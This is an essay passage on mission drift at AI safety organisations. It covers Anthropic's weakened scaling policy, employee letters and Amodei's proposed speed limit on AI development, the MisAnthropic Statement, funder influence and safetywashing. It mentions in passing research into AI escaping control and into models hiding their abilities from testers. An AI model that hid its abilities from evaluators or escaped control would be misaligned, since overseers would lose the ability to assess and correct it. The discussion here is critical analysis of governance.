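| Security against theft by governments | A commitment for later models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI that does AI research | A written case for safety once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | The threshold applies only when a model could fit two years of progress into one |
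| Nuclear and radiological risks | Included | Removed without explanation |

The promise was always weaker than it looked. The first version let Anthropic loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also let it loosen them if any competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, though Anthropic said it would then press the US government to act. Williams and Freund fault the company for letting people think the promise was binding. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now consider such promises worthless.

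By the tests above, this was a change of plan. Anthropic had a written policy, changed it on a known date, and explained most of the changes, but not the missing nuclear category. It is harder to say whether the change was justified. Anthropic had known since 2023 that competitors might not stop, which is why it wrote an escape clause. It later learned that its tests were inconclusive and that governments weren't stepping in.

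Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, then warmed to it. They reasoned that Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. They preferred dropping it openly because the escape clause would have encouraged the company to understate how much risk it was adding. They also noted that Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum number of safety staff or a board vote before releasing very capable models.

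Other companies may respond by lowering their own standards. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which weaker commitments speed up development, and faster development gives every company a reason to weaken its commitments further.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's speed limit

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). By early August, according to Willison (2026), the statement had 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who now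 runs a competitor.

The signatories asked for the ability to slow AI development without promising to use it, which is probably why OpenAI could endorse the effort. In its endorsement, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI wrote that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Signing a letter that an employer supports is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, so the signatures are weaker evidence of conviction than Coxon's departure was. But they do make it harder for those companies to dismiss a slowdown as an outsiders' idea.

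In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and argued that companies had to slow down so that safety work could keep up. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) replied that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, so it should not be the one to set the pace.

Anthropic's requests to Congress did not match the essay. In October someone leaked a draft bill that the company had shared with a few congressional offices. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the draft would have overridden significant parts of state law. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, replied that the draft put older proposals into legal language and that the ideas about pacing were too new to include. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this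 reply missed the point, because legislators treat a draft as a statement of what a company wants.

In the second part of his essay, published on 30 November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He proposed five elements for the law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the general pace of progress. He still rejected a pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that careful companies can build it safely. He wrote that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise.

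Anthropic also adopted a small speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that this period could grow over time. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

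The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the offer to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 km/h to 85. He assumed that six more generations of Claude might come between the start of rapid self-improvement and far more dangerous systems. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. The actual delay from the 14-day waits would probably be less than 12 weeks, because the previous model can keep doing research during each wait. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors don't seem to have expected the wait to cost much.

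The promise to stop is also vaguer than the one Anthropic gave up in February. The old policy named abilities that would trigger new safeguards. Amodei didn't say what evidence would convince him that nobody can build AI safely, so outsiders can't tell whether he has ignored that evidence.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff, and quietly weakening its pledges. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the share sale, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and that the statement had over 1,000 signatures by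 24 November.

The signatories have little else in common. They include Nate Soares; Holly Elmore of PauseAI US; Émile Torres, who traces AI safety back to eugenics; and Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationist movement. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, as saying that the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything". Like the Pro-Human AI Declaration, the statement proposes no law. Verdon wants everyone to build AI faster, so his signature is poor evidence that Anthropic is building it too fast.

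The accusations differ in strength. Anthropic has certainly weakened a pledge, but "quietly" is the wrong word for version 3.0, which the company announced with a long explanation. The lobbying charge fits the leaked bill, but fits California's vetoed SB 1047 less well. Lansing (2026) writes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047 but, after winning amendments, told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

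The verdict also depends on whether "safe" means safer than other companies or safe enough. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral but not to Anthropic. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, still signed the statement, which isn't necessarily a contradiction. The organisers say they singled out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company. Hendrycks has advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors.

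Amodei had answered similar criticism in October, after Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed nine of Anthropic's actions, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and the February policy. Amodei gave his own list of decisions that cost the company money: supporting a California safety law, blocking dangerous biology questions aggressively, delaying Mythos, and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. He defended the policy change but conceded that Anthropic could have handled three of Calvin's nine items better. Decisions that cost a company money are better evidence than slogans, although Mowshowitz suspects that other considerations forced some of these.

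### A community that builds AI and campaigns against it

Hendrycks and Amodei both signed the 2023 statement about the risk of extinction from AI, but they now disagree about what would happen if Anthropic stopped competing. Anthropic makes the world safer by continuing if its competitors would otherwise go just as fast with less care, but more dangerous if its lead makes them hurry. Amodei admits to "a real tension", because a leading company can influence the others more but also speeds up the field.

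A purpose such as "reduce the risk from AI" can't settle whether a group has drifted, since people can cite it to justify both buying a million chips and blockading the building that houses them. It is even less useful once people believe that safety requires being in front. After a White House agreement on superintelligence in 2026, Anthropic said that "you can't do safety from second place". On that view, anything that makes the company faster counts as safety work, so the purpose no longer rules anything out. Amodei weakens the claim in a footnote to his November essay, which says that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

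Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), sets a stricter test for insiders in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He argues that anyone who sets out to build superintelligence on the grounds that the race can't be stopped has an even greater duty to try to change that. By this standard, Amodei's call for a legal speed limit counts in his favour, but his 14 days count for very little.

The rest of the community also has some influence over the companies because it supplies them with recruits and credibility. Withholding either would put pressure on Anthropic but also leave fewer cautious people inside it. Community leaders don't have to make one choice for everybody. A careers adviser, for example, can recommend a particular safety team without endorsing the company, and can tell applicants what Coxon said when he left.

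### How funders change a group's work

A funder can change what a group does without giving an order. Suppose a research group set up to study how AI systems might escape control spends $600,000 a year on that work and $400,000 on testing models for cyberattacks. Each year the funder renews the testing grant in full, because the results are easy to judge, and cuts the other grant by 20%. After three years the group has about $307,000 for its original subject, whose share of the budget has fallen from 60% to 43%. Applicants elsewhere notice which proposals get funded and write similar ones.

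The risk is high in AI safety because so few people fund it, and some of them have ties to the companies. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Moskovitz's foundation, led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. None of this shows that anyone gave a grant in bad faith. The Center for AI Safety took money from that foundation and still organised the statement against Anthropic, but a small group with one donor may hesitate to do the same.

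Anthropic itself could soon become a major source of money. Amodei's October list included a gift of 5% of stock to a public benefit fund. If that means 5% of the whole company, it was worth about $75 billion at the price of the share sale. A fortieth of that would match the total that the thirteen main AI safety funders expected to give in 2026. Groups that inspect or criticise AI companies should decide, before anyone offers them such money, whether they would accept it.

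### Safetywashing

Safetywashing means presenting ordinary product work as safety. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute accuses Anthropic of this, saying it marketed itself with a "veneer of safety" while giving too little attention to the harm its current models could do.

Mission drift can be hard to detect because some work serves both safety and commercial aims. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed training from human feedback partly to make AI systems pursue what people want. The same method later made ChatGPT pleasant enough to attract millions of users.

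In a 2024 paper, Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues looked for safetywashing in benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. They combined many models' results on ordinary tests into one score for general ability, then checked how closely safety test scores correlated with it. Several correlated strongly, so a company could report progress on safety just by releasing a more capable model.

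Their method suggests a simple way to correct safety scores for capability. Suppose a new model scores 75 on a safety test and its predecessor scored 60. If models as capable as the new one typically score 74, only one of the 15 points reflects work on safety. Some dangers, such as knowledge useful for making weapons, also grow with capability, so a company has to do extra work just to keep those risks from rising.

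A useful test for work that has no score is whether a company would do it even if nobody feared a catastrophe. A retailer would pay for a filter that stops its chatbot from insulting customers. It would be much less likely to pay for research into whether a model hides its abilities from testers. The filter is useful, but it isn't evidence that people are more likely to keep control of advanced AI.

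Nonprofits can do this too. A student group might add one lecture on risk to an ordinary machine-learning course and call the whole course AI safety.

### Signs of drift

Placement rates and view counts can rise while a programme drifts from its mission, so organisers need to record which team each graduate joins as well as which employer. A fellowship might find that 30 of its last 50 graduates work at AI companies, 12 of them on safety and 18 on making models more capable. If those two numbers were reversed three years earlier, the fellowship has shifted towards training people for capabilities work.

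Promising a team a specific share of the budget is useful because people can check whether the team received it. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of superintelligence. Former staff later told reporters that the team never received it, and OpenAI dissolved the team within a year.

Groups rarely announce that they have dropped a demand. The Future of Life Institute's index notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Anyone can look for such changes by comparing a group's policies from different years.

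### Safeguards

Most of these cost little if a group adopts them before it has much to lose:

- **Write down the purpose and its limits.** A testing charity could state that it exists to find dangerous behaviour in advanced models, and that it will not sell services to any company whose models it evaluates.
- **Publish every version of a policy with the changes marked.** Anthropic lists its old policies on one page, most of them with a marked-up copy. Version 3.0, which made the largest changes, has none, so readers have to compare the texts themselves.
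- **Set a trigger in advance and let an outsider judge it.** A fellowship could agree to end its partnership with a company if fewer than half of the graduates hired there join safety teams two years in a row, with a university researcher doing the counting. OpenAI's charter lacked such a judge.
- **Let someone inspect the work and publish what they find.** Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to that of employees. Its own risk reports still get an independent review only in special cases, which Williams and Freund compare to grading one's own homework.
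- **Limit dependence on one donor.** A group could cap any donor at 40% of its budget and save six months' costs, so that it can turn down a grant that would change its work.
- **Pay for criticism.** Once a year, a group could pay a former employee to write the best case that it has drifted, and publish the case along with its reply.
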